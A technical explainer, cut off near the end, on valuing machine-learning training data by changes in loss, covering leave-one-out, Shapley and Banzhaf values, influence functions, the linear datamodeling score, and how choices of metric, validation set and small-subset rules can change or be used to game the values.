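# Limits of valuing training data by changes in loss

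## What it means to score a training point by a change in loss

Data valuation gives each example in a machine-learning model's training set a number, its data value, that measures how much the example contributed to the trained model. It is part of a wider field, data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour depends on individual training examples. Most methods in either field compare how well the model performs with the example in the training set to how well it would have performed without it. Researchers usually measure performance by a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse, so an example's value is a change in loss.

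Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its predictions, to minimise the average loss over the training examples, called the training loss. The validation loss is the average loss over examples kept out of training. People normally care about the validation loss, since a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter moves a little, and every entry is zero at a minimum of a smooth loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move, and so how sharply the loss curves.

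A model with one parameter illustrates most of what can happen. The model predicts the same number $\theta$ for every input and is trained on three points, 2, 4 and 9. With squared error, the training loss is the average of $(\theta-2)^2$, $(\theta-4)^2$ and $(\theta-9)^2$. Its gradient is $2(\theta-5)$, its Hessian is 2 everywhere, and its minimum is at the mean of the points, 5. The only validation example has target 4, so the trained model's validation loss is $(5-4)^2=1$.

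### Values from retraining

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, set up the problem in the form that most later work uses. They start from a fixed training set, a learning algorithm and a performance metric, and they treat the last two as black boxes. Putting the boxes end to end gives a utility function. For any subset $S$ of the training set,

$$U(S)=\text{score}(A(S)),$$

where $A$ trains a model on $S$ and the score says how good that model is. The score can be accuracy, or the loss with its sign flipped so that higher is better. In the example, $A$ takes the mean of the points in $S$ and the score is minus the squared distance from that mean to 4.

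The simplest data value is the leave-one-out value. Write $N$ for the whole training set and $n$ for its size. Then

$$\phi_{\text{loo}}(i)=U(N)-U(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

Without the 2, the model predicts 6.5 and its validation loss is 6.25, up from 1, so the 2 is worth 5.25. Without the 4, it predicts 5.5 and the loss is 2.25, so the 4 is worth 1.25. Without the 9, it predicts 3, which is as far below the target as 5 was above it, so the loss stays at 1 and the 9 is worth 0.

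Leave-one-out has an obvious weakness. It examines each point only in the company of all the others, so two copies of a crucial example can both score near zero, because whichever one goes, the other remains. Semivalues deal with this by averaging over companies of every size. The marginal contribution of point $i$ to a subset $S$ is $U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)$. Let $\Delta_j(i)$ be the average of that quantity over all subsets of size $j-1$ that leave $i$ out. A semivalue is then

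$$\phi(i)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\omega_j\,\Delta_j(i),\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n}\omega_j=1,$$

and the only thing that distinguishes one semivalue from another is the choice of weights, as Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, lay out. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the largest subsets, $\omega_n=1$. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 to divide the gains of a coalition among its members, gives every subset size the same weight, $\omega_j=1/n$. The Banzhaf value comes from the study of weighted voting and gives every individual subset the same weight. Since there are far more middling subsets than very small or very large ones, that works out at $\omega_j=\binom{n-1}{j-1}/2^{n-1}$.

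Computing a Shapley value requires choosing a prediction for a model trained on no data. Here we use 0, which gives a loss of 16. Adding the 2 first lowers the loss from 16 to 4, a contribution of 12. Adding it second raises the loss by 1 if the 4 came first and lowers it by 22.75 if the 9 did, for an average contribution of 10.875. Adding it last contributes the 5.25 already found. The mean of 12, 10.875 and 5.25 is 9.375, which is the Shapley value of the 2. The same arithmetic gives 9.375 for the 4 and −3.75 for the 9. The 2 and the 4 tie only because of the numbers in this example. Compared with the 2, the 4 contributes four units more when added first, the same on average when added second, and four units less when added last.

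The three Shapley values add up to 15, which is the improvement from the empty model's loss of 16 to the full model's loss of 1. Game theorists call this property efficiency. The leave-one-out values add up to 6.5 and the Banzhaf values (9.75, 9.75 and −3.375) to 16.125, but neither total has a particular meaning. Changing what the empty model predicts shifts every Shapley value by the same amount. If it had predicted 4, its loss would have been zero and each point would have scored 5.33 less, which would have kept the points in the same order but moved them all relative to zero. Anyone who treats a negative Shapley value as a sign of harmful data is therefore relying on a convention about what an untrained model predicts.

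Ghorbani and Zou defended their version, Data Shapley, on grounds of fairness. A point that never changes the score should get zero, two points that always contribute equally should get equal values, and when the score is a sum, the values should add up in the same way. They state that these conditions force the Shapley form up to a constant, and that leave-one-out fails them. But as written, leave-one-out and Banzhaf both satisfy all three conditions. Efficiency is the further condition that singles out Shapley. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) presents it this way, and describes semivalues as the whole family that remains when efficiency is dropped. It also reports the argument for dropping efficiency, which is that a utility such as accuracy is seldom money and many applications need only the ranking. That argument is persuasive for cleaning a dataset, but much less so for paying people,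 where somebody has to divide a fixed sum.

### The influence function

All of these values require retraining the model at least once per example. The influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the trained model alone. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s and 1980s to find the observations that most affected a fit, often on datasets of a few dozen points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into modern machine learning.

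Instead of deleting an example, give it a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and ask how the best parameters move. Let $R(\theta)$ be the training loss, $L(z,\theta)$ the loss on a single example $z$, $\hat\theta$ the trained parameters and $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ the parameters that minimise $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

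With $\epsilon=0$ this reduces to $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$. The derivation relies on convergence here, because the equation already fails at $\epsilon=0$ if training stopped before the gradient reached zero.

Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon$ to zero, which requires a loss with second derivatives. The first term gives the Hessian $H$ of the training loss times the rate at which the parameters move, and the second leaves the gradient on $z$. Rearranged,

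$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Dividing by the Hessian requires it to have an inverse. Koh and Liang ensure this by assuming a strictly convex loss with a positive definite Hessian, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction. This assumption also guarantees a unique optimum, which the derivation needs because it treats $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ as a single path starting at $\hat\theta$. If the loss had several minima, retraining could end at a different one, and derivatives at the original minimum could not predict that.

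Deleting an example from a training set of size $n$ amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. One more application of the chain rule carries the change in parameters through to the validation example:

$$\text{rise in validation loss on removing } z\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{val}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

When utility is minus the loss, a point's leave-one-out value is the rise in loss when that point is removed. In the example, the validation gradient is 2, the inverse Hessian is ½ and the gradient on a training point $x$ is $2(5-x)$. The estimate is therefore $2(5-x)/3$, or 2 for $x=2$, 0.67 for $x=4$ and −2.67 for $x=9$.

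### Why the methods disagree

| Training point | Prediction without it | Leave-one-out value | First-order estimate | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 5.25 | 2 | 9.375 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 9.375 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | −2.67 | −3.75 |

The loss here is a perfect bowl, the model is exactly at the bottom, and the arithmetic is exact. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) lists five sources of error that separate influence functions from leave-one-out retraining: starting from the trained model instead of from scratch, the damping constant added to stabilise the Hessian, parameters that have not converged, inexact solvers, and a linear approximation. Only the linear approximation is present here, so it accounts for the whole gap between the third and fourth columns, and it is used twice.

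The error enters first in the parameters. Removing the 2 moves the prediction from 5 to 6.5, a shift of 1.5, but the influence function gives a shift of 1. It divides by the curvature of the full training set, although removing the point also removes a third of that curvature. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows how to correct this for a large class of models that includes logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The correction multiplies each estimated shift by $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature that it supplies. For the mean of three points, $h$ is 1/3, the factor is 1.5, and the corrected shifts are exact.

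The correction barely matters when there are many examples and few parameters. In Koh and Liang's logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, predicted changes closely matched actual changes for the 500 training points with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image. The correction matters much more when the number of parameters is close to or above the number of examples. On five datasets of images, text and sound, Rubinstein and Hopkins deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training set and refitted the model. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version was close to the actual effect.

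The estimate's second linear approximation is of the validation loss. At a prediction of 5, the loss falls as the prediction moves towards the target of 4, and the estimate assumes that it keeps falling at the same rate. If the 9 is removed, this implies a validation loss of 1 − 2.67, or −1.67, which is impossible for a squared error. The prediction actually moves past the target to 3, where the loss is again 1. Correcting only the parameters makes the estimate worse, because the corrected shift of −2, multiplied by the same slope, gives an estimated change in loss of −4. Computing the actual loss at the corrected prediction of 3 gives the right change, 0.

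The gap between leave-one-out and Shapley has a different cause. Both columns are exact, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one point and keeping the rest. The Shapley value measures a point's average effect when points are added in random order, and its effect when added early counts for a lot. Training on the 9 alone is worse than having no data (−9). Adding the 9 hurts a model trained only on the 4 (−6.25), helps one trained only on the 2 (1.75), and makes no difference to one trained on both. Its Shapley value of −3.75 is the average of these effects over all orders, but someone who deletes the 9 because of that value will find that the loss does not change.

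Leave-one-out and Shapley values are different quantities, so more computation would reduce the error in approximating either one but not the difference between them. A user has to decide which one the task calls for before asking how accurately a method estimates it.

### Checking scores against retrained models

Researchers test a set of scores by retraining the model on altered training sets and checking whether the scores predicted the results. One version removes a single example at a time and measures the correlation between the predicted and actual changes. For the influence estimates above, this leave-one-out correlation is 0.86. The software library described in *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes this correlation as a benchmark. It also includes the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary,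 Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes as the standard metric in the field.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) defined the LDS in *TRAK*. Fix a test example and an output function, the number to be read off the model for that example, such as its loss. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each containing the same fraction $\alpha$ of it. Train a model on each subset and record its output. Separately, predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS for that test example is the Spearman correlation between the two lists, which compares only their rank orders:

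$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\{f(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

Here $f(S_j)$ is the output of the model trained on $S_j$, and $\tau_i$ is the score of example $i$. Averaging over test examples gives the method's LDS. A value of 1 means the orders agree exactly, and 0 is the value expected by chance. Training usually involves randomness, so Vary and colleagues define the target as the expected output over repeated trainings on each subset. Evaluators approximate this expectation by averaging several runs.

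With three training points, one can use every subset of a given size. Suppose the output is minus the validation loss and the subsets are the three pairs. The pair 2 and 4 gives the best model, 2 and 9 the next best, and 4 and 9 the worst. The summed influence estimates rank the pairs in the same order, so the influence function gets a perfect LDS of 1, even though it wrongly predicted that deleting the 9 would help. Leave-one-out also scores 1, as it always must on subsets that omit just one point. The Shapley values tie two of the pairs and score 0.87. On single points, the ranking of methods reverses. Leave-one-out and influence drop to 0.5 because both put the 2 above the 4, while Shapley stays at 0.87. A reported LDS therefore has to be accompanied by the subset size.

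*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a rank correlation such as the LDS cannot show whether predicted changes have the right size. Summing scores also loses information. In one of the paper's experiments, with the training data in eight groups, a nonlinear predictor of retraining outcomes reached a rank correlation of 0.738 when it predicted each subset directly, but only 0.386 when it was reduced to one score per group and the scores were summed. In the three-point example, summing the leave-one-out scores values the 2 and the 9 together at 5.25, but when both are deleted, the model predicts 4 and the validation loss falls to zero.

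### What people use the scores for, and what can undermine them

One use of these scores is debugging. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing most of the children from the training data so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such child, the influence scores of the four training children were 30 to 40 times as large as the next largest score, while the model's coefficients had not clearly shown the cause. This kind of debugging only requires the scores to identify the most influential training points correctly.

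Filtering requires a reliable ranking of the lowest-scoring points. In Ghorbani and Zou's disease-prediction experiments, deleting the patients with the lowest Shapley values and retraining improved accuracy on held-out patients. Ghorbani and Zou also asked how to compensate each of a thousand patients whose records had trained a model. Payment depends on the scores' actual values, which depend on conventions such as the empty model's prediction. Explaining a single output, the purpose Park and colleagues emphasise, requires scores for that prediction rather than for average performance.

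Three choices can undermine the scores in any of these uses: the loss that defines "better", the state of the model when the points are scored, and the number of retrainings the budget allows.

Choosing a loss includes choosing the examples on which to measure it. If the validation target changes from 4 to 5, the leave-one-out values become 2.25, 0.25 and 4, and the point 9, previously worthless, becomes the most valuable of the three. The influence estimates all become zero, because the model's prediction now equals the target and the slope of the loss there is zero. Ghorbani and Zou regard such dependence as reasonable and even desirable, because data that helps with one task need not help with another. Tamine and colleagues are less comfortable with it, arguing that when several equally defensible metrics for a single task rank the data differently, a practitioner has no principled way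 to choose among the rankings.

The scores depend on the state of the model because the influence function takes its gradients at one setting of the parameters. Suppose training starts from a prediction of 0 and stops early, at 3.5. The prediction is now below the target instead of above it, and the same formula gives −0.5, 0.17 and 1.83. The 2 changes from the most helpful point to a harmful one, even though the data are the same. Neural networks rarely satisfy the convergence and convexity conditions.

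Computing exact Shapley values requires training a model on every subset of the data, so the available compute limits how many points can be valued exactly. Three points have eight subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Training a neural network twice on the same subset also gives two different losses, and Wang and Jia found that this variation alone can change how the points rank between runs.

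## Choosing how the trained model is scored

Data values depend on the metric used to score the model, even when every model the valuation needs has already been trained and saved. For example, suppose a classifier labels people ill or healthy, and 20 of the 50 people in the test set are ill. Without a certain training example, the classifier flags 15 people as ill and is right about 10 of them. With the example, it flags 18 and is right about 11. Accuracy, the share of people labeled correctly, falls from 70% to 68%, because the classifier catches one more ill person but raises two more false alarms. The F1 score rises from 0.571 to 0.579. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is the number of ill people correctly flagged, so it doesn't count healthy people who are labeled correctly. The same training example is therefore harmful under accuracy and helpful under F1, and a hospital could reasonably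 use either metric.

### Accuracy, F1 and log loss

Tamine and colleagues measured how much such disagreements change the ranking of a whole dataset. They took 100 training points and 50 test points from each of eight public datasets and trained logistic regression models. They scored the same models, trained on the same random sequence of subsets, with every metric, so only the metric could change the ranking. They compared rankings with the Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

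The table shows how values based on accuracy correlate with values based on F1, and then with values based on log loss. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. Its sign is flipped here so that higher is better.

| Dataset | Accuracy and F1, Shapley | Accuracy and F1, Banzhaf | Accuracy and log loss, Shapley | Accuracy and log loss, Banzhaf |
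|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| 2dPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, Shapley values based on accuracy and those based on F1 put more than 97% of pairs in the same order on the Breast dataset. On Credit they agree on only a quarter of pairs, so reversing the accuracy ranking would bring it closer to the F1 ranking.

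Banzhaf values are steadier than Shapley values on seven of the eight datasets when the metric changes from accuracy to F1. The exception is Pol, at 0.40 for Banzhaf and 0.67 for Shapley. When the metric changes from accuracy to log loss, the Banzhaf rankings agree less well than the Shapley rankings on five of the eight. Rankings under accuracy and log loss may differ partly because accuracy is coarse. With 50 test points, it can only move in steps of 0.02, so a training example that shifts the model's probabilities without flipping a prediction changes the log loss but not the accuracy.

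The utility also includes the learning algorithm. Tamine and colleagues kept accuracy as the metric, replaced logistic regression with a neural network on four of the datasets, and concluded that the algorithm matters less than the metric. Their results clearly support this only on Titanic, where the Spearman correlation between Shapley rankings was 0.71 between the two algorithms and −0.20 between accuracy and F1. On Breast the algorithm mattered more, with a correlation of 0.62 between algorithms and 0.99 between metrics. On Heart and Wind the two changes altered the rankings about equally. The comparison overstates the algorithm's effect a little, because the network's random initialisation varied between runs and some of the disagreement must be noise.

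### How far a metric can turn before the ranking changes

For a yes-or-no classifier, two numbers determine most of the usual metrics. Let $\lambda$ be the share of test points that the model correctly labels positive, $\gamma$ the share that it labels positive at all, and $q$ the share that really are positive. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=1-q+2\lambda-\gamma,\qquad F_1=\frac{2\lambda}{q+\gamma}.$$

Semivalues are linear, so a training point's value under a weighted sum of two utilities is the same weighted sum of its values under each. Tamine and colleagues compute each training point's value once with $\lambda$ as the utility and once with $\gamma$, then plot the two values as coordinates. They call the resulting set of plotted points the dataset's spatial signature. Under the utility $a\lambda+b\gamma$, a training point's value is $a$ times its first coordinate plus $b$ times its second, so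 ranking the data by value is the same as ordering the plotted points by how far they lie along the direction $(a,b)$.

Accuracy corresponds to the direction $(2,-1)$. F1 is a ratio, so they replace it with its linear approximation near $\lambda=\gamma=0$, which is proportional to $\lambda$ and has the direction $(1,0)$. In their checks, this approximation reordered at most about 2% of pairs. The two directions are 27 degrees apart, and the practical effect of choosing one over the other depends on how many pairs of points swap order as the direction turns between them.

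Their robustness measure, $R_p$, is the average angle the direction must turn from a random start before $p$ pairs have swapped, divided by 45 degrees. That is the largest average possible, so 1 is the most stable result. With 100 training points there are 4,950 pairs, so $p=500$ is about a tenth of them. On Titanic, $R_{500}$ is 0.058 for Shapley and 0.44 for Banzhaf, or turns of about 3 and 20 degrees.

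The measure is highest when the cloud lies on one line through the origin, because the order of the points then stays the same until the direction passes the perpendicular to that line, when it reverses completely. Banzhaf clouds lie close to such a line on all the datasets. Banzhaf puts most of its weight on medium-sized subsets, and on Titanic a point's effects on $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are most closely correlated at those sizes. On Breast they are closely correlated at every size, so the choice of semivalue hardly matters there.

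$R_p$ averages over every direction, including some that nobody would defend, such as a metric that falls when the model finds more true positives. On Pol, $R_p$ is higher for Banzhaf than for Shapley (0.19 against 0.09), indicating greater robustness, even though accuracy and F1 disagree more under Banzhaf. Someone choosing between two particular metrics learns more by comparing the rankings they produce. The analysis of competing metrics also leaves out log loss, which depends on predicted probabilities that $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ do not record. Tamine and colleagues list this as a limitation, and the table suggests that it is a serious one.

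### Rescaling the score

Accuracy and F1 can disagree about which model is better. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, study choices that seem to matter much less, such as applying an increasing transformation to the score. For example, mean squared error and its square root can rank the training data differently, even though they always rank models the same way and so lead to the same choice of model.

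Three training points, A, B and C, are enough for this to happen. Subtracting B's Shapley value from A's cancels every term in which both points or neither appear, which leaves

$$\phi(A)-\phi(B)=\tfrac12\big[U(A)-U(B)+U(AC)-U(BC)\big].$$

Suppose the models trained on A, B, AC and BC have mean squared errors of 64, 81, 25 and 9. If utility is minus the mean squared error, A's value minus B's value is ½(−64 + 81 − 25 + 9) = 0.5, so A is worth more than B. If utility is minus the root mean squared error, the difference is ½(−8 + 9 − 5 + 3) = −0.5, which reverses the ranking.

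In squared error, point A beats B by 17 when each is used alone, and B beats A by 16 when each is added to C. Taking square roots shrinks A's advantage to 1 but B's only to 2, because a square root shrinks gaps between large numbers more than gaps between small ones. The Shapley value adds up comparisons made at different levels of error, so the scale of the score affects how much each comparison counts.

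Leave-one-out ranks A and B by a single comparison. A's value is $U(ABC)-U(BC)$ and B's is $U(ABC)-U(AC)$, so B ranks higher whenever BC is a better model than AC. This holds for both the squared errors and their roots. With any number of points, leave-one-out ranks each point by the model trained without it, and the most valuable point is the one whose absence leaves the worst model. An increasing transformation of the score cannot change the order of those models or the sign of a leave-one-out value. It does change the size of the values, so payments in proportion to them would still change.

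The three points from the previous section, 2, 4 and 9, behave in the same way. Their Shapley values under squared error were 9.375, 9.375 and −3.75. Under absolute error they are 1.58, 2.08 and −0.67, so the 2 and the 4 are no longer tied, and the 4 has the higher value. The leave-one-out values change from 5.25, 1.25 and 0 to 1.5, 0.5 and 0, but their order stays the same.

Shapley rankings sometimes stay the same under an increasing transformation of the utility. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) considers pairs in which one example is at least as good as the other when added to any subset of the remaining examples. The nonzero terms in the difference between their Shapley values then all have the same sign, so no increasing transformation can reverse their order. This holds for every pair if the utility is an increasing function of a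 sum of fixed weights, one per example.

They argue that it generally holds between a clean example and a mislabelled one, and their experiments are consistent with this. On clean datasets, training sets built from the examples with the highest Shapley values were hardly better than random ones, and sometimes worse. After the researchers flipped a large share of the labels, the same procedure matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets, judged on the validation set used to compute the values. Rescaling the score therefore poses much less risk to a filter for bad labels than to a ranking of good examples.

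### Subsets too small to train on

Diehl and Wilson identify a second ambiguity, which concerns models that nobody would build. They imagine an analyst who fits an ordinary linear regression with 100 input variables to 1,000 records. To compute Shapley values, the analyst must score every subset of the records, including those with fewer than 100, on which ordinary regression has no unique solution. The analyst could use a regularised method for those subsets, on the grounds that anyone with only 80 records would have done so, or could score them as if no training had taken place, on the grounds that 80 records are useless for the purpose. Neither choice affects the model trained on all 1,000 records.

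The treatment of small subsets matters because the Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight. For 1,000 records, a tenth of the weight falls on adding a record to fewer than 100 others, when one more record can change a model most. Some software applies a default without telling the user. Diehl and Wilson found that OpenDataVal, a benchmark library for data valuation, by default ignores subsets of fewer than five examples, whatever the model or dataset.

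In the example with 2, 4 and 9, suppose we treat a single point as too little to train on and give every one-point subset the untrained model's loss of 16. The first point added then contributes nothing, and the second gets credit for the whole improvement from 16 to the loss of the pair.

| Training point | Shapley value, all subsets trained | Shapley value, single points untrained |
|---|---|---|
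| 2 | 9.375 | 6.54 |
| 4 | 9.375 | 4.54 |
| 9 | −3.75 | 3.92 |

Both columns add up to 15, but the value of the 9 changes sign. Most of its negative value came from the terrible model trained on it alone, and that model is never trained under the new rule. The tie between the 2 and the 4 also breaks, this time in favour of the 2. The leave-one-out values do not change, because they involve only the full set and the three pairs. Banzhaf values would hardly change in a large dataset, because almost none of its subsets are very small.

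### Cost ratios, payouts and gaming

The remaining ambiguity is how much weight to give each kind of mistake. Diehl and Wilson express this with net benefit, a metric from medical decision-making, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate multiplied by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ sets the weight of a false positive. At $p=0.5$ the two rates count equally, and at $p=0.6$ the false positive rate counts one and a half times as much, but few people could say confidently which of these values is right for a given clinic or bank.

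The experiments tested each ambiguity separately on three classification and two regression datasets, using logistic and ridge regression. For small subsets, they compared rules that treated any subset below a threshold size as untrained, with thresholds up to 10% of the dataset. For rescaling, they compared mean squared error with its square root, and for costs, they used 100 settings of $p$ between 0.5 and 0.6. They measured the gap between each example's best and worst outcome.

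The researchers scaled the Shapley values so that the average was 1. On a credit dataset, the choice of small-subset rule changed the median example's value by about 5, and some values by as much as 15. On the same scale, the 9 in the small example goes from −0.75 to 0.78.

Ranks were also unstable for the median example, though every dataset had some examples whose rank barely changed. Banzhaf ranks were robust to the small-subset rule, but about as unstable as Shapley ranks under rescaling and different costs. When the task was to delete the lowest-ranked 10% of the data, the choice of utility changed the outcome for 2% to 5% of all examples, which is equal to between a fifth and a half of the number deleted.

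The person computing the values can abuse this freedom if they have a stake in the result. Diehl and Wilson call a valuation gameable if someone can find, with modest extra computation, a defensible utility that is nearly the most favourable one for a chosen group. If there are only a few metrics to choose from, the valuator can compute the values under each and keep the most favourable. With small-subset thresholds, the valuator can store the average scores for each subset size and reuse them for every threshold, without training another model.

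A cost ratio is even easier to choose in a group's favor. Net benefit is linear in the cost ratio, so the group's total value is too, and the best ratio for the group must be at one end of the permitted range. The valuator needs to calculate the value only at the two ends. In tests on random groups containing 10% of the data, members' gains and losses did not simply cancel out, so a whole group could gain value. Nothing in the final report would look wrong, because an honest analyst might have picked any utility on the list.

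Leave-one-out resists rescaling and small-subset rules, but it still depends on the costs and undervalues duplicated examples, so Diehl and Wilson do not conclude that everyone should use it. Because it takes little computation, a dishonest valuator can also search more alternatives, although an honest one can check more.

### The validation set

The values depend on which validation examples are used, even when all the examples come from the right population. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the input features of validation examples and left the training data unchanged. They used nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case from the most similar training examples and for which exact Shapley values take little computation. The noise changed the values systematically, shrinking them towards zero and leaving fewer of them positive.

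This happens because noise changes which training examples are a validation example's neighbours. Near the boundary between two classes, helpful and harmful contributions tend to cancel, which narrows the spread of values. Far from the boundary, noise usually leaves the prediction unchanged but redistributes the credit for it, and fewer training examples have a positive total. Shen and colleagues regard this as a drawback of protecting privacy by blurring data. It could also matter in a marketplace where each buyer supplies a validation set, since a buyer with noisier data would see fewer sellers with positive values.

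One proposed correction, tested on six real datasets, rescales the scores from boundary and non-boundary examples separately, then shifts the total until the share of positive values matches that under the clean validation set. The corrected scores have nearly the right spread and the right number of positives, but the procedure adjusts them to match on exactly those features. It also needs the clean validation scores as a reference, and anyone who has those could use them directly.

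The number of validation examples also matters, though a few can be enough for a crude task such as finding corrupted training examples. *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that trains a second model to choose useful examples. With noise in 20% of the training examples, the method found the corrupted ones reasonably well using 100 to 400 validation examples, and 10 were enough on Adult, a dataset of census records. However, the method measures a different kind of value from Shapley's, and finding corrupted examples is easier than ranking the good ones.

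Averaging over the validation set also discards information. Wang and colleagues give an example with three data owners and a test covering three equally important topics. In the first case, each owner has data on a different topic. In the second, the first two owners have data on the same two topics and the third has data on the remaining one. Every owner has a Shapley value of one third in both cases, so a buyer can't determine which case applies from the Shapley values alone. But a buyer who can afford data from only two owners needs to know. In the first case, any pair covers two topics. In the second, the first two owners together cover only two topics, while either of them with the third covers all three. More generally, Wang and colleagues prove that if the utility can be any function, Shapley values are, in the worst case, no better than guessing for deciding which of two subsets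 is better.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) reply in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that real models do not produce just any utility function. They attribute the poor results to the use of overall validation accuracy, which combines several tasks that different training examples help with. When they measured correctness on a single validation example instead, a given training example mostly either never hurt that prediction or never helped it, whatever else was in the training set. They prove that if this always holds, the sum of a subset's Shapley values is a good guide to its utility. They therefore compute values for each validation example separately and combine them so that further support for a prediction counts for less once the chosen data already support it. This improved selection on a range of datasets and models, which suggests that some failures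 blamed on Shapley values come from giving each training example a single value when the validation set contains several tasks.

Tian and colleagues' remedy still leaves open what to measure on each prediction, since correctness, loss and margin can give different answers.

### Is a value always relative to a purpose?

Many researchers would be untroubled by most of these results because, like Ghorbani and Zou, they expect the value of data to depend on what the data are for. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, state that a valuation is relative to the chosen utility and is not an intrinsic property of the data.

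They also found that values can stay broadly consistent when the scoring changes, unlike in the reversals above. They valued nine sources of preference data, which are pairs of responses with one marked as better, used to fine-tune language models. They scored the results with three different reward models, which are models that grade responses. Sources that contributed a lot under one reward model usually contributed positively under the others. This may be partly because they valued whole datasets rather than single examples.

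Just and Kang (2023), in *LAVA*, see a data value's dependence on the learning algorithm as a defect, because someone pricing a dataset or deciding which source to buy from next may not know what model the buyer will train. Their proposed value does not depend on any learning algorithm, but it compares the training data with a validation set, so the user still has to say what the data are for.

The appeal to purpose works well for some of the choices in this section and badly for others. If a clinic knows what a false alarm costs, that settles the cost ratio, and it may also settle the choice between accuracy and F1. Diehl and Wilson accept that some dependence on the metric and the test set is part of the task. But "predict house prices accurately" does not settle whether to square the errors or take the root, since both lead to the same model. For that, the user has to know how much each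 improvement is worth, for example in money, and not just which of two models is better. The small-subset rule requires the user to decide how much a model trained on 80 records would be worth, even though nobody intended to train one. The Shapley value requires all of these judgments. Leave-one-out uses only the full model and models trained on one example fewer, so a stated purpose goes much further towards fixing its result.

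### Fixing the utility and reporting what survives

A practitioner can limit the damage by writing down the whole utility before computing any values: the metric and any transformation of it, the decision threshold, the cost ratio, the validation set, the score of an untrained model, and the rule for small subsets. This prevents anyone from choosing the utility after seeing who gains. Where money is at stake, Diehl and Wilson doubt that disclosure will be enough and suggest outside constraints, such as agreement among the contributors or industry standards.

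The next step is to recompute the values under every alternative that a reasonable critic might prefer. Diehl and Wilson credit Tang and colleagues with repeating their 2021 valuation of chest X-rays for other models and test sets, and suspect that most people skip this because even one valuation takes a lot of computation. But a practitioner who saves each trained model can try a new metric, cost ratio or validation set just by scoring the saved models again. Only a new learning algorithm, or a new way of training on small subsets, requires more training. Every alternative should use the same subsets, as in the experiments by Tamine and colleagues, so that sampling noise is not mistaken for a disagreement between metrics.

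What to report depends on the decision. For cleaning a dataset, it is safest to delete only the examples that fall below the cut-off under every alternative utility, and to have someone check those that fall below it under only some. For payment, each contributor should see their share under the utility fixed in advance and the range of shares under the alternatives. For a ranking, the useful result is the list of pairs whose order never changes. With the points 2, 4 and 9, the 9 has the lowest Shapley value under squared error, absolute error and the rule against single-point training, but the order of the 2 and the 4 depends on the utility, as does whether the 9's value is negative. A buyer could therefore justify paying the least for the 9, but not charging its owner for harming the model.

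## Choosing what to measure on a single prediction: loss, margin or another function

Explaining a single prediction requires an output function, which gives a number for how the model did on one test example. Koh and Liang used the obvious choice, the loss on that example. But adding up the scores of training examples predicts a classifier's loss poorly, and TRAK and datamodels, two well-known attribution methods, measure something other than loss.

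### Why the loss flattens out

Consider a classifier with two possible labels. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct one, its log-odds are $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the log loss, also called cross-entropy, is

$$L=-\log p=\log(1+e^{-f}).$$

Raising a classifier's log-odds for the correct class from 0 to 2.31 takes the probability from 50% to 91% and cuts the loss by 0.60. The same increase from 4.60 takes the probability from 99% to 99.9% and cuts the loss by only 0.009, about 66 times less, because the loss is already near zero and can't fall below it.

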